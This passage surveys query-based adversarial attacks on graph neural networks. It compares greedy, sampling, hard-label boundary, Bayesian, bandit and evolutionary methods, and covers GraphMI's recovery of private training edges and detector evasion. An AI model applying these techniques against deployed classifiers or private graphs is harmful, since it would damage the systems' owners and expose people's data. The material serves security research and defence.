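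A simple calculation shows why larger random groups do worse. Suppose the effects of flips are additive, independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The total effect of n random flips then has a standard deviation of σ√n. Half of all groups raise the loss, by 0.8σ√n on average, so their average gain per flip is 0.8σ/√n. The next table uses these assumptions to calculate theoretical gains for 100 flips on the 1,045-node graph.

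| Method | Queries | Expected rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack on all pairs | 54.5 million | 380σ |
| Score all pairs once, flip the best 100 | 545,491 | 380σ |
| Best of 300 random pairs, 100 times | 30,001 | 290σ |
| Single random flips, kept if the loss rises | about 200 | 80σ |
| Random groups of 25, kept if the loss rises | about 9 | 16σ |

The first two methods gain the same amount only because the calculation assumes that flips don't interact. The calculation also makes random choice look better than it often would be in practice. On a real graph, most flips may have almost no effect on a given target while a few have a large one, and a small random sample will usually miss those few.

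### Separating the effects of flips made together

An attacker who keeps or rejects a whole group of flips uses only whether the loss rose. The attacker can learn more by recording the loss for many random sets of flips and working out how much each flip contributed. The methods below are derived from known statistical results, not taken from reports of tested attacks.

Suppose the attacker includes each flip m in a set with probability p_m, independently of the others. Let s_m be 1 if the set includes the flip and 0 if not, and let F be the expected loss over all such sets. Then

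∂F/∂p_m = average of (L − b) · (s_m − p_m) / [p_m(1 − p_m)]

where L is the loss on the sampled graph and b is any constant. To check this with a single edge, let p = 0.5, b = 0, and let the loss be 0 without the flip and D with it. The expression is 2D when the sample includes the flip and 0 when it doesn't, which averages to D, the correct slope.

Averaging the expression over samples gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of F. Each query contributes to the estimate for every pair, and the model only receives actual graphs. The expression is the 0/1 version of the REINFORCE rule that Qiu and colleagues linked to random directions for continuous inputs. The baseline b again reduces noise and works best near the average loss.

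With b equal to the average loss, the same p for every flip, and effects that add up, one sample's estimate for flip m has a variance of

(sum of D_k² over all other flips k) + D_m² · (1 − 4v)/v, where v = p(1 − p)

The first part comes from the other flips in the set, whose effects act as noise in the estimate for flip m. Suppose each set on the 20-node graph with 190 pairs contains five flips on average, so p = 5/190, and every flip changes the loss by D, up or down. The variance is then about 224D², so a single sample is typically wrong by 15 times the effect. Bringing the standard error down to D/2 takes about 900 queries, whereas testing the flips one at a time takes 191 and gives exact answers.

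Noisy queries change this comparison. With the earlier figures of s = 0.01 and D = 0.005, testing 190 flips one at a time takes 16 repeats each, or 3,040 queries in all. The sampled estimate reaches the same accuracy with about 1,520, because each query now measures five flips instead of one. Linear regression does better still. It looks for the set of effects D_1, …, D_M that best explains all the recorded losses together:

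L ≈ L_0 + D_1 s_1 + D_2 s_2 + … + D_M s_M

This takes account of the other flips in each set instead of treating them as noise, and needs roughly 800 queries.

Ordinary regression needs more queries than there are candidates, but the attacker can use fewer if only a few edges have strong effects. Suppose exactly one of eight candidates raises the loss and the others have no effect. The attacker tests three sets: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 5, 7}. If the loss rises with the first and third sets but not the second, the strong edge must be candidate 3. This takes three queries plus one for the unchanged graph, instead of eight plus one. With several strong edges of different sizes, the attacker can use the lasso, which is regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute effects. The penalty sets most of the estimated effects to zero and leaves a short list to retest.

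On a large graph, the size of the sets limits the saving. If each query can contain at most 100 flips, covering all 545,490 candidates once takes 5,455 queries. The attacker could then repeatedly split each promising set in half, isolating one edge in about seven more queries. The total would still be about a hundredth of the 545,491 queries needed to test the flips one by one.

This works only if the strong edges stand out. If the other flips have random effects with a standard deviation of σ, the total for a group of 100 varies by about 10σ, and the highest total among 5,455 groups would reach about 37σ by chance. A strong edge with a smaller effect could easily be missed. A harmful flip in the same group can also cancel its effect.

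The sampled gradient and the regression both measure a flip's average effect over random choices of the other flips, so interactions between flips affect both. Suppose two flips each lower the loss by 0.1 alone but raise it by 0.3 together. The average effect of either flip is −0.1 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that the other flip is in the set. If each set includes half of all candidates, the average effect is +0.15, and the attacker finds a pair that a greedy attack would reject. With sets of 100 flips from 545,490 candidates, p is about 0.0002 and the two flips almost never appear together, so the attacker sees only their separate effects.

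## What if the model returns only a label?

When a model returns only the predicted class, most single flips have a loss difference of exactly zero, so a greedy attack can't rank them. Testing random groups of flips doesn't help much either. Mu and colleagues, who designed a 2021 attack on graph classifiers for this setting, also tested a random attack on COIL, a set of graphs made from pictures of objects in 100 classes. With about 1,600 queries per graph, the random attack succeeded on only 9.25 per cent of the graphs.

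The attacker therefore needs a number that varies while the label stays the same. Mu and colleagues use the distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

### Measuring a distance with labels alone

Suppose first that the input is an image. The attacker picks a direction, which is a pattern of pixel changes, and adds more of it until the label changes. The amount needed is the distance to the decision boundary in that direction. Changing the direction slightly usually changes the distance only slightly, so the attacker can search for directions with shorter distances.

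Binary search finds the distance. The attacker starts with one point that the model labels correctly and one that it labels incorrectly, then queries the midpoint. If the midpoint is labeled correctly, it replaces the first point; otherwise, it replaces the second. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. In practice, that precision usually takes about 20 queries per direction, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). The attack on structured data in *Boundary on the Table* (2025) gets the two starting points by making larger and larger random changes until the label switches.

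Binary search finds a boundary, but not always the nearest one. If the label goes from right to wrong, back to right and then to wrong again, the midpoints may miss the first change.

### From distances to edge flips

For a graph, Mu and colleagues give each pair of nodes a weight between 0 and 1 and flip the edge between them once the weight reaches 0.5. The attacker uses the fractional weights only in its own calculations, so the model always receives an actual graph. In the relaxed attack by Xu and colleagues, however, the model has to process fractional edges.

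A direction is a list of weights θ_m, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The distance to the boundary is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which flipping every pair with λθ_m ≥ 0.5 changes the label

As λ grows, pairs flip in order of weight, largest first. If three pairs have weights 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the first flips at λ = 0.625, the second flips at λ = 0.833, and the third never flips. If the label changes only after both flips, the distance is 0.833. A direction in effect ranks the candidate flips, and binary search finds how far down the ranking the attacker has to go to change the label.

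The attacker wants few flips, though, and a short distance doesn't guarantee that. Mu and colleagues illustrate this with two directions that reach the boundary at equal distances, one at the point (0.61, 0.35) and the other at (0.5, 0.5). The first point flips one pair and the second flips two. Counting the flips would separate them, but a count moves in jumps and has no useful slope. Mu and colleagues instead add up how far the scaled weights exceed 0.5:

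p(θ) = Σ clip(g(θ)·θ_m − 0.5), summed over all pairs m

Here clip replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1.

This sum can rank directions in the wrong order. In the illustration, it is 0.11 for the direction that flips one pair and 0 for the direction that flips two, so an attacker who minimises it chooses the second. If all the flipped pairs have equal weights, they reach 0.5 together and the sum is zero, however many there are. When the weights are well spread out, the sum tends to grow with the number of flips, which may be why the attack works in practice. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their new problem may not have the same solution as the original.

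### Finding a starting point

The attack first needs a direction in which the label changes. To find one, Mu and colleagues split the graph into clusters of closely connected nodes and test random sets of flips inside each cluster, then between pairs of clusters, and finally across the whole graph. They move to the next stage only if they have found no set that changes the label. They expect flips in different parts of a graph to interfere with each other more than flips in the same part. For each cluster, they flip a random share of its node pairs, repeat this five times per node in the cluster, and keep the smallest set that changes the label.

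Clustering mainly improved the starting sets and saved few queries on two of the three datasets. On NCI1, a set of molecules in two classes, the search took 437 queries with clusters and 463 without. With clusters, it found a successful set for 88 per cent of the graphs instead of 59 per cent, and the average number of flips fell from 43.09 to 12.57. A theorem in the paper gives a saving exponential in the fourth power of the number of clusters, but it applies to exhaustive searches, which are too large to run with or without clusters.

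### Comparing two directions with one query

The next stage makes small random changes to the direction and looks for ones that lower p. Computing p for every new direction would take a binary search each time, but the attacker only needs to know whether p goes up or down. Mu and colleagues find this out with a single query:

1. Add a small random vector to the current direction, whose p is known.
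2. Calculate how far along the new direction the sum of excess weights equals the current p. This takes no queries.
3. Query the graph at that point.
4. If the label is already wrong, the attack has crossed the boundary sooner, so p is lower in the new direction. If the label is still right, p is taken to be higher.

In each round, the attacker repeats the test with 100 random vectors. For each vector, the attacker keeps only the signs of the entries and reverses them if p fell. The attacker then averages the results and moves the weights against the average. This is the random-direction estimator used on images, with every entry of each estimate reduced to its sign.

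On IMDB, a set of social networks in two classes, the one-query test cut the average number of queries per attack from 12,943 to 1,800, or 13.9 per cent of the original number. The figures for COIL and NCI1 were 16 and 18 per cent. Success rates stayed the same and the number of flips hardly changed, so measuring the exact sizes of the differences added little. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* saves queries in a similar way, by testing two directions at the same distance and dropping one as soon as it fails to change the label.

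The next table compares the starting search with the full attack at a budget of 20 per cent. The flip counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Dataset | Success, starting search | Flips | Queries | Success, full attack | Flips | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 89% | 8.88 | 175 | 92% | 4.33 | 1,622 |
| IMDB | 79% | 17.27 | 293 | 82% | 16.19 | 1,800 |
| NCI1 | 88% | 12.57 | 437 | 89% | 7.16 | 1,822 |

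Most of the attack's success comes from random sets of flips within and between clusters. The boundary search uses 76 to 89 per cent of the queries and mainly reduces the number of flips, by about half on COIL but only 6 per cent on IMDB.

### Is the objective smooth enough for the proof?

Mu and colleagues' convergence proof bounds the average size of the gradient of p during the attack. A gradient near zero would mean that small changes of direction no longer help. They assume that the gradient never exceeds a size σ and that it changes gradually as the weights change.

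An objective with a threshold can't satisfy the assumption of gradual change everywhere. Suppose the label changes only after the attacker flips both of two pairs, P and Q, and let r be P's weight divided by Q's. The attack reaches the boundary when the smaller weight, scaled by λ, equals 0.5. If P has the larger weight, p is 0.5(r − 1), and if Q has the larger weight, p is 0.5(1/r − 1). The slope of p therefore jumps from −0.5 to +0.5 as r increases past 1.

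Sometimes a small change in the weights makes p itself jump. Suppose flipping P alone changes the label, but flipping Q alone or both together leaves it unchanged. If P's weight is slightly larger than Q's, P flips first and the attack finds a boundary. If Q's weight is slightly larger, Q flips first and neither flip changes the label, so these two flips never reach a boundary. Such interactions are plausible, since Akhondzadeh and colleagues found pairs of flips whose joint effect had the opposite sign from their separate effects.

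Mu and colleagues checked the limit on the gradient's size using five IMDB graphs, on which the gradient stayed around 0.1. They did not test whether the gradient changes gradually.

Even if both assumptions held, the proof would guarantee little at the paper's settings. Its bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as the attack runs longer. For a 20-node graph with 190 node pairs and 100 random vectors per round, the constants in the proof make this term at least 13σ. But the proof already assumes that the gradient never exceeds σ, so the bound adds no information. The evidence that the attack works therefore comes from experiments.

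### The results of 2021

The main target was a graph isomorphism network, a common design for classifying whole graphs. According to the paper's introduction, the attack succeeded on about 92 per cent of the NCI1 graphs with a budget of 10 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for RL-S2V, the reinforcement-learning attack by Dai and colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the success rate is 89 per cent with a budget of 20 per cent, because a larger budget shouldn't lower the success rate. The advantage over RL-S2V is clearer on IMDB, where the attack succeeded on 72 per cent of graphs with a budget of 15 per cent, compared with less than 40 per cent for RL-S2V.

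The budget is also larger than the introduction suggests. The introduction describes it as a share of the graph's edges, but the formula divides the number of flips by the number of node pairs. The average NCI1 graph has 30 nodes, which make 435 pairs, and 32 edges. A budget of 10 per cent therefore allows 43 flips, so the attacker could delete every edge and have 11 flips left.

The successful attacks used much less than this. On COIL, 4.33 flips is about 8 per cent of the average number of edges. On NCI1, where each edge stands for a chemical bond, 7.16 flips is 22 per cent. A graph with that many changed bonds describes a different molecule or an impossible one. The correct class may have changed too, but the success rate counts every changed prediction as an error by the model.

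### Two defences

Mu and colleagues trained a second graph network to detect attacked graphs. On COIL, with a budget of 20 per cent, 47.50 per cent of the attacked graphs evaded this detector. Detection was easier on IMDB, where the attack flips more edges, and one detector missed only 13 per cent of the attacked graphs.

These detectors were trained on examples of the same attack, which a real defender might not have. When Mu and colleagues instead trained them on graphs from the white-box attack by Xu and colleagues, the detectors missed about 70 per cent of the attacked NCI1 graphs. False alarms are another problem. The best detector on NCI1 missed 25 per cent of attacked graphs and flagged 20 per cent of normal ones. If one graph in a thousand were an attack, that detector would raise about 266 false alarms for every attack it caught.

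The other defence filters the adjacency matrix before the model uses it. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns of varying strength. The defender keeps only the strongest patterns, expecting a few flips to affect mostly the weak ones. Keeping more than about 35 per cent of the patterns preserved accuracy but left the attack's success rate fairly high. Keeping fewer stopped more attacks but usually reduced accuracy, sharply on NCI1 and COIL. Even with 95 per cent of the patterns removed, the attack still succeeded on as many as 40 per cent of the NCI1 graphs it targeted.

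The filtering test appears to use graphs that the attack made against the unfiltered model. An attacker who queried the filtered model could search for flips that survive the filter, so the test may overstate how well filtering protects the model.

### Using labels to reconstruct a private graph

If a model labels every node, the attacker can use the error rate instead of a boundary distance. On Cora, a single query returns 2,708 labels, so the error rate changes in steps of about 0.0004, whereas the error on one label is either 0 or 1. In GraphMI, the attack from *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the attacker uses the error rate to try to recover the private edges of the graph on which a model was trained, such as friendships in a social network, rather than to cause misclassification.

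The attacker knows every node's features and label and can query the model. GraphMI searches for a graph that makes the model predict the known labels, favouring few edges and edges between similar nodes. It assumes such a graph will resemble the private one. The white-box version uses the gradient of the model's ordinary loss. On Cora, it ranked a real edge above a random unconnected pair 86.8 per cent of the time. Comparing the nodes' features without using the model achieved 80.3 per cent.

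The label-only version replaces the ordinary loss with the error rate and estimates the gradient from symmetric differences along 100 random directions. Unlike the attack by Mu and colleagues, this method needs the model's predictions for fractional edges, so it works only with a service that accepts fractional edges as input.

The random steps are also very small. Each has a length of 0.01 spread over Cora's roughly 3.7 million node pairs, so it typically changes each edge value by about 0.000005. Many steps may therefore change no labels. The estimate then reflects only the preferences for few edges and for similar neighbours, which the attacker could calculate without queries.

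GraphMI's convergence proof assumes that the loss is differentiable, so it doesn't apply to the label-only loss. That loss is the error rate, which is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a label changes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also propose a version that submits only actual graphs. A reinforcement-learning program adds one edge at a time and gets a reward of 1 if the model's accuracy rises or stays the same, and −1 if it falls. The reward is in effect the sign of a loss difference for a whole flip, except that an edge with no effect gets the same reward as one that raises accuracy. When the model returns only labels, many edges are likely to have no visible effect.

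Labels can also reveal whether a graph was in the training data, which *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) studies. The attack requires separate data from the same field to train a comparison model.

### Adding nodes instead of flipping existing edges

An attacker on a social network may be unable to change friendships between other people but can usually open new accounts. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method of Mu and colleagues to this case by adding new nodes to a graph and searching only over edges that involve those nodes. Mu and colleagues had decided against adding nodes because the result depends heavily on where the new nodes go and the attacker can't delete existing edges.

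When new nodes could make up at most 15 per cent of the graph, the best versions of the attack succeeded on 65 per cent of COIL graphs, 54 per cent of IMDB graphs and 63 per cent of NCI1 graphs. With a 10 per cent limit, success on IMDB fell to 28 per cent, or 21 of 76 graphs. In 14 of those 21 cases, the label changed as soon as the new nodes joined the graph, before the boundary search began.

On IMDB, the attacks reportedly flipped between 104 and 192 edges on average, which is surprisingly high. When three new nodes are added to a graph of 20, only 63 pairs involve a new node, so these averages must reflect some much larger graphs or a different way of counting. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the decision boundary may be further away when there are only two classes.

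They chose the new nodes' features at the start and left better ways of choosing them to future work. Later injection attacks do optimise the features, but not always with labels alone. In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) copy the target node's features to a new node, then change a few values at a time and keep changes that lower the margin. This needs class scores, because most changes would not alter the label. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, Lan and Yuan (2026) choose the new nodes' features and edges together, using information about each class to guide the search. *PEANUT* needs only one query, but that query must return scores or internal representations for the nodes.

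Attacks that rely entirely on a surrogate model don't need the target model's scores. Gao and colleagues report competitive success rates for their query-free attack against five model designs and three defences. Hiding a model's scores makes loss differences much harder to use, but it doesn't stop this kind of attack.

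## Do other search methods use the same queries better?

Several other search methods need far fewer queries than a greedy attack that tests every flip, and some can also find flips that work only in combination. But the published experiments barely compare them with plain loss-difference scoring at the same number of queries, so it is unclear how much of their advantage would remain.

### Flips that work only together

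A greedy attack scores flips one at a time, but their effects can interact. Suppose an attacker can flip two of three candidate edges. Flipping edge 1 alone raises the loss by 0.3, and flipping edge 2 or edge 3 alone raises it by 0.2. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} each raise it by 0.5, but {2,3} raises it by 0.9. The greedy attack flips edge 1 first because that raises the loss most, and then reaches 0.5 whichever edge it flips next. It misses the best pair even though every measurement is exact. Testing all pairs would find the best one with three queries here, but a node in Cora has 2,707 possible edges, which make about 3.7 million pairs.

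Greedy choice does have a guarantee if the gains are monotone and submodular. Monotone means that another flip never lowers the loss. Submodular means that a flip never gains more after other flips than it would have gained before them. If f(S) is the rise in loss from a set of flips S, the second condition is

f(S with m) − f(S) ≥ f(T with m) − f(T)

for every set T that contains S and every flip m outside T. Let OPT be the rise from the best set of B flips. The guarantee follows in four steps:

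1. Adding the whole best set to the flips already made would bring the rise to at least OPT, because no flip lowers the loss.
2. Tested one at a time on the current graph, the flips in the best set have gains that add up to at least the remaining gap, because flips never gain more together than separately.
3. At least one of these B flips therefore closes 1/B of the gap, and the greedy attack picks a flip that is at least as good.
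4. After B rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B · OPT.

If the gains are submodular, the greedy attack gets at least 75 per cent of the best possible rise with two flips, and at least 63 per cent with many. In the three-edge example it gets only 56 per cent. This is possible because the gains there aren't submodular, since flipping edge 3 gains 0.2 alone but 0.7 after edge 2.

A graph neural network may meet neither condition. In the earlier example of a node whose margin is an average, deleting neighbour b lowers the attacker's loss by 0.25, so the loss isn't monotone. Deleting neighbour a raises the loss by 0.50 if b is still present but by 0.75 if b has already been deleted, so the loss isn't submodular either. The number of misclassified nodes can also fail to be submodular. If a node's prediction changes only after two flips, the first flip adds no misclassified nodes and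 the second adds one.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues found real examples of interaction on CoraML, where some pairs of flips have a joint effect opposite to their separate effects. The two edges in each pair share a node, which makes interaction more likely, so these examples don't show how common such pairs are in the whole graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also write that a greedy approach can find the best solution for budgets of up to two flips, but the three-edge example shows that this isn't always true. Choosing the largest loss difference guarantees the best result only for a single flip.

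### Scoring a flip by what can follow it

Reinforcement learning can account for interactions between flips by scoring each flip by the best result the attacker can reach after it. RL-S2V, the 2018 attack by Dai and colleagues, trains a neural network to estimate this score, known as a Q-value. In the three-edge example, the correct Q-values for the first flip are 0.5 for edge 1 and 0.9 for edges 2 and 3. An attack that has learned these values starts with edge 2 or 3 and finds the best pair. RL-S2V chooses one end of the edge and then the other, so it scores about 2N nodes per flip instead of every pair of nodes.

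In its basic form, RL-S2V gets a reward only after the last flip. The reward is 1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right, so RL-S2V can attack a model that returns only labels. But each series of flips produces only one yes-or-no answer, so RL-S2V needs many attempts to learn which flips mattered. If the model returns scores, the attacker can use the final loss as the reward instead.

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), object that RL-S2V has to query the model repeatedly on a separate set of graphs before it can attack new ones. These extra queries matter less if the attacker has many targets. For example, 100,000 training queries would add 1,000 queries to each attack if there were 100 targets, but only one if there were 100,000.

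Reinforcement learning is still used. Lan and Yuan apply it to attacks that add a single node, with separate limits on the node's edges and features and a limited number of queries.

### Predicting the loss before querying

Wan and colleagues' own attack, GRABNEL, saves queries by predicting which flips are worth testing. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a simple statistical model to the losses measured so far and uses that model to choose the next query. GRABNEL works as follows:

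1. Describe each altered graph by counting its local patterns. Each node starts with a label based on its features, then gets a new label that combines its own label with its neighbours' labels. After a few rounds, the attack counts how often each label occurs.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from these counts. The regression sets most coefficients close to zero and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
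3. Search for a flip whose predicted loss is high or very uncertain. This step queries only the regression.
4. Query the real model with that flip, add the result to the data and refit the regression.
5. After a fixed number of queries, keep the flip that raised the loss most and start again from the altered graph.

The regression in the previous section had a separate unknown for every candidate edge. GRABNEL's regression can use the results from one edge to predict the effect of flipping others. If joining two nodes raised the loss, it predicts a similar rise for another pair with matching surroundings, even if the attacker has never tested that pair.

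GRABNEL still chooses one flip at a time, so it would also reach only 0.5 in the three-edge example. It can reverse an earlier flip, but this doesn't help when the budget is two and the first flip was wrong.

In the main experiments, GRABNEL could make up to 40 queries per allowed flip and at most 20,000 per graph. The number of flips allowed was 3 per cent of the square of the number of nodes. A 40-node graph would therefore allow 48 flips and 1,920 queries, whereas a greedy attack that retested every pair would take 36,313 queries. The table shows the percentage of graphs that the model classified correctly after each attack. IMDB-M contains networks of actors, COLLAB contains networks of scientists, and PROTEINS contains graphs of proteins. GIN is the graph isomorphism network, and the genetic search is an earlier method by Dai and colleagues.

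| Model and data | No attack | Random search | Genetic search | White-box gradient | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, IMDB-M | 50.5 | 47.4 | 47.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |
| GCN, PROTEINS | 71.7 | 19.5 | 14.9 | 50.6 | 10.8 |
| GCN, COLLAB | 79.7 | 67.0 | 58.6 | 36.7 | 35.4 |
| GIN, IMDB-M | 48.9 | 40.4 | 39.7 | 37.6 | 38.2 |
| GIN, PROTEINS | 70.5 | 23.2 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 |
| GIN, COLLAB | 80.8 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 54.0 | 57.3 |

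GRABNEL beat both other black-box methods in every row, but by widely varying margins. On PROTEINS, the budget was large enough that random search fooled the models on most graphs. GRABNEL's advantage was larger on COLLAB, where the graphs are bigger and random sets of flips seldom worked. The white-box gradient attack beat GRABNEL in three of the six rows. But against the GCN on PROTEINS, it did much worse than random search, which at least measures the loss on actual graphs.

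Wan and colleagues also found that successful flips tend to lie close together. On PROTEINS, GRABNEL succeeded about as often when it could add edges only between nodes at most two steps apart. A greedy attacker could use the same restriction to test fewer pairs.

### Testing whole sets of flips

An attacker can avoid the greedy attack's mistake by testing complete sets of flips. *Derivative-free optimization adversarial attacks for graph convolutional networks* (2021) does this with general-purpose optimisers from Nevergrad, an open-source library. Its attack, DFDA, represents a set of five flips at the target node as five numbers, each identifying the node at the other end of a flipped edge. The optimiser proposes sets, DFDA measures the loss for each, and the optimiser uses the results to propose more. DFDA tests three sets in each iteration, so its usual 100 iterations take about 300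 queries.

The choice of optimiser mattered little in the paper's only direct comparison, an attack on one Cora node. After five flips, the margin was between −0.65 and −0.75 with the four more elaborate optimisers and −0.67 with random search. One node is too few to rank the optimisers, but random search was good enough to make the model misclassify it.

Using one of the better optimisers, DFDA then attacked 50 Cora nodes separately with five flips each. It succeeded on 68 per cent with about 30 queries, 82 per cent with 75 and 94 per cent with 300, but 600 queries gave no further improvement. Testing every possible edge at the target before each of the five flips would have taken 13,526 queries. The task was fairly easy, though, because a Cora node has only four edges on average, fewer than the five flips allowed.

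Wang and colleagues also test whole sets of edges at the target node, but they treat the search as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A player repeatedly chooses a machine, sees only what that machine pays, and has to balance trying new machines against returning to good ones. In Wang and colleagues' attack, each choice is a set of flips and the payoff depends on the model's loss. The attacker keeps a weight for every possible edge, adds a tiny random vector to the weights, flips the edges with the five largest results, and makes one query. The gradient estimate is

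ĝ = (N/δ) · L · u

where u is the random direction, δ its step size and L the measured loss, which here is the margin the attacker wants to lower. This is the random-direction estimate without the subtraction, which saves a query per direction at the price of much more noise.

Wang and colleagues show that the attack's regret, the total amount by which its results over T queries fall short of the best possible result, grows no faster than √N · T^(3/4). The average shortfall per query therefore approaches zero as T increases. But for Cora and the default 50 queries, this formula gives an average shortfall of about 19.6 if we ignore its unknown constant factor. A margin between probabilities ranges from −1 to 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 2, and the formula's average drops below 2 only after about 458,000 queries. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which a GNN doesn't generally have,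 and its bound on the error from rounding weights to actual flips doesn't shrink as queries increase.

With the printed settings of δ = 0.000001 and an update rate of 0.0001, one update on Cora moves the weights by 270,800 times the loss, but the weights must stay in a region less than 1 unit across. When the attack brings them back into that region, their new values depend almost entirely on the latest random direction. That direction had almost no influence on the graph the attacker queried, because its step was too small to change which weights were largest. If followed exactly, the printed algorithm therefore does little more than try random sets of five edges. The code used in the experiments may have worked differently.

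In those experiments, the bandit attack succeeded on more than 80 per cent of target nodes in three citation networks, while RL-S2V succeeded on at most 80 per cent. RL-S2V needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to achieve similar success. The paper doesn't make clear whether that figure includes the queries for training RL-S2V. If it doesn't, the difference in queries would be larger for a small number of targets.

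### Combining good sets

Evolutionary search also tests whole sets, and it builds new sets from parts of successful ones. In EvA, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, the search usually works as follows:

1. Create 1,024 random sets of flips, all within the budget.
2. Score each set by the model's accuracy on the target nodes after those flips.
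3. Keep the best sets and combine parts of good sets to make new ones.
4. Replace about 1 per cent of the flips with other flips chosen at random.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 500 rounds.

In the three-edge example, suppose the search has kept the lists (2,1) and (1,3), which each raise the loss by 0.5. Joining the first half of one to the second half of the other produces (2,3), which raises it by 0.9, without estimating the effect of edge 2 or edge 3 separately. But on a large graph, the search could still miss a useful pair if neither edge belongs to a set that scores well for some other reason.

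On CoraML, a GCN classified 81.1 per cent of test nodes correctly before the attack, and EvA reduced that accuracy more than PR-BCD did. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also removed EvA's main improvements to see which ones mattered. The table gives accuracy after the attack.

| Attack | Budget of 5% of the targets' edges | Budget of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic genetic search, using cross-entropy | 78.9 | 76.9 |
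| With random changes focused on the remaining targets | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| With accuracy as the score instead | 54.0 | 48.3 |
| With both changes (EvA) | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| PR-BCD | 66.5 | 58.5 |

Most of the improvement over basic genetic search came from changing the score. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attack can waste flips on nodes that are already misclassified. A greedy attack on many nodes would have the same problem if it ranked flips by cross-entropy. PR-BCD already uses a margin-based loss that reduces this problem, so the loss alone probably doesn't explain why EvA outperforms it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that PR-BCD gets stuck at solutions that small changes can't improve, whereas EvA explores more widely.

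EvA rates sets of flips by accuracy when it attacks many nodes, so it needs only labels. For a single target, it uses a margin instead and needs scores. PR-BCD did better than EvA with one flip per target, but EvA did better with two or more. After up to ten flips, PR-BCD had failed on 16 CoraML nodes and EvA on 2. These results are consistent with interactions between flips mattering, although EvA also differs from PR-BCD in using no gradients. With a budget of one, an attacker who tested every flip would do at least as well as either method.

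With a population of 1,024 over 500 rounds, EvA uses up to 512,000 evaluations, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic for some attackers. A full greedy attack would need even more. The target nodes in the CoraML experiment were 10 per cent of the graph, or 281 nodes, and 749,989 possible edges have at least one end among them. A greedy attack would have to test each of these edges once just to choose the first flip.

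Extra computation improved EvA's results when it went into larger populations and more rounds, but larger blocks and more steps barely changed PR-BCD's. However, PR-BCD did slightly better on the much larger Ogbn-Arxiv network with a budget of 1 per cent, reducing accuracy to 66.3 per cent, compared with 66.9 per cent for EvA when it attacked all the targets together. Dividing the targets into groups lowered EvA's figure to 61.1 per cent, but this improved PR-BCD too.

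*GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) uses evolutionary search to add new nodes, choosing their features and edges together. This gives even more possibilities than flipping edges. A single new node with five edges can connect to a graph the size of Cora in about 10^15 ways, not counting the choice of features.

### Attacks that make no queries

Some attackers use the graph's structure or a surrogate model to choose changes, and never query the target model. Jiaqi Ma, Shuangrui Ding and Qiaozhu Mei, in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), score each node by its estimated influence on others, based on how often random walks link them. Their attack changes the features of selected nodes. It raised the model's loss much more than its error rate, so a large rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean that many predictions changed.

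Changing features also tends to be less effective than flipping edges. With four changes per Cora node, DFDA succeeded on 88 per cent of nodes by flipping edges and on 14 per cent by changing features. Importance scores could still help an attacker who makes queries. Wan and colleagues suggest using them to decide which parts of a graph GRABNEL tests more often.

The DFDA experiments give some idea of what queries add to a surrogate-based attack. They compared DFDA with Nettack, which chose its flips on a surrogate, across three datasets, three models and four budgets. DFDA had the higher average success rate in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Nettack did slightly better in the other three, all on Cora with budgets of two or four flips. DFDA's lead was sometimes large, as with eight flips on Citeseer, where it succeeded on 98 per cent of nodes and Nettack on 74 per cent.

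DFDA's advantage might have been larger in an evasion attack, where the model is not retrained after the graph is altered. In these experiments, DFDA queried a model trained on the clean graph, but the final test used a model retrained on the altered graph. The queried model therefore differed slightly from the final one, though it was still closer to it than Nettack's simplified surrogate was.

Of the two attacks from 2026 mentioned earlier, PEANUT needs one query and Blackknife needs none. But PEANUT adds nodes and Blackknife swaps edges, so we can't infer from their results how many queries a search over ordinary edge flips would need.

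### Can the results be compared?

The next table lists typical results for these attacks. The RL-S2V result comes from the experiments by Wang and colleagues, and the Nettack result comes from the DFDA paper.

| Attack | Target | Feedback | Queries | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V | One node, citation networks | Scores | 50, possibly excluding training | 5 flips by default | At most 80% success |
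| Bandit attack | One node, citation networks | Scores | 50 | 5 flips by default | More than 80% success |
| DFDA | One node, Cora | Scores | About 300 | 8 flips | 95% success |
| Nettack | One node, Cora | None | 0 | 8 flips | 85% success |
| GRABNEL | Whole graph, PROTEINS | Scores | 40 per allowed flip | 3% of nodes squared | Accuracy falls from 71.7% to 10.8% |
| EvA | 281 nodes together, CoraML | Labels | Up to 512,000 | 5% of the targets' edges | Accuracy falls from 81.1% to 53.0% |

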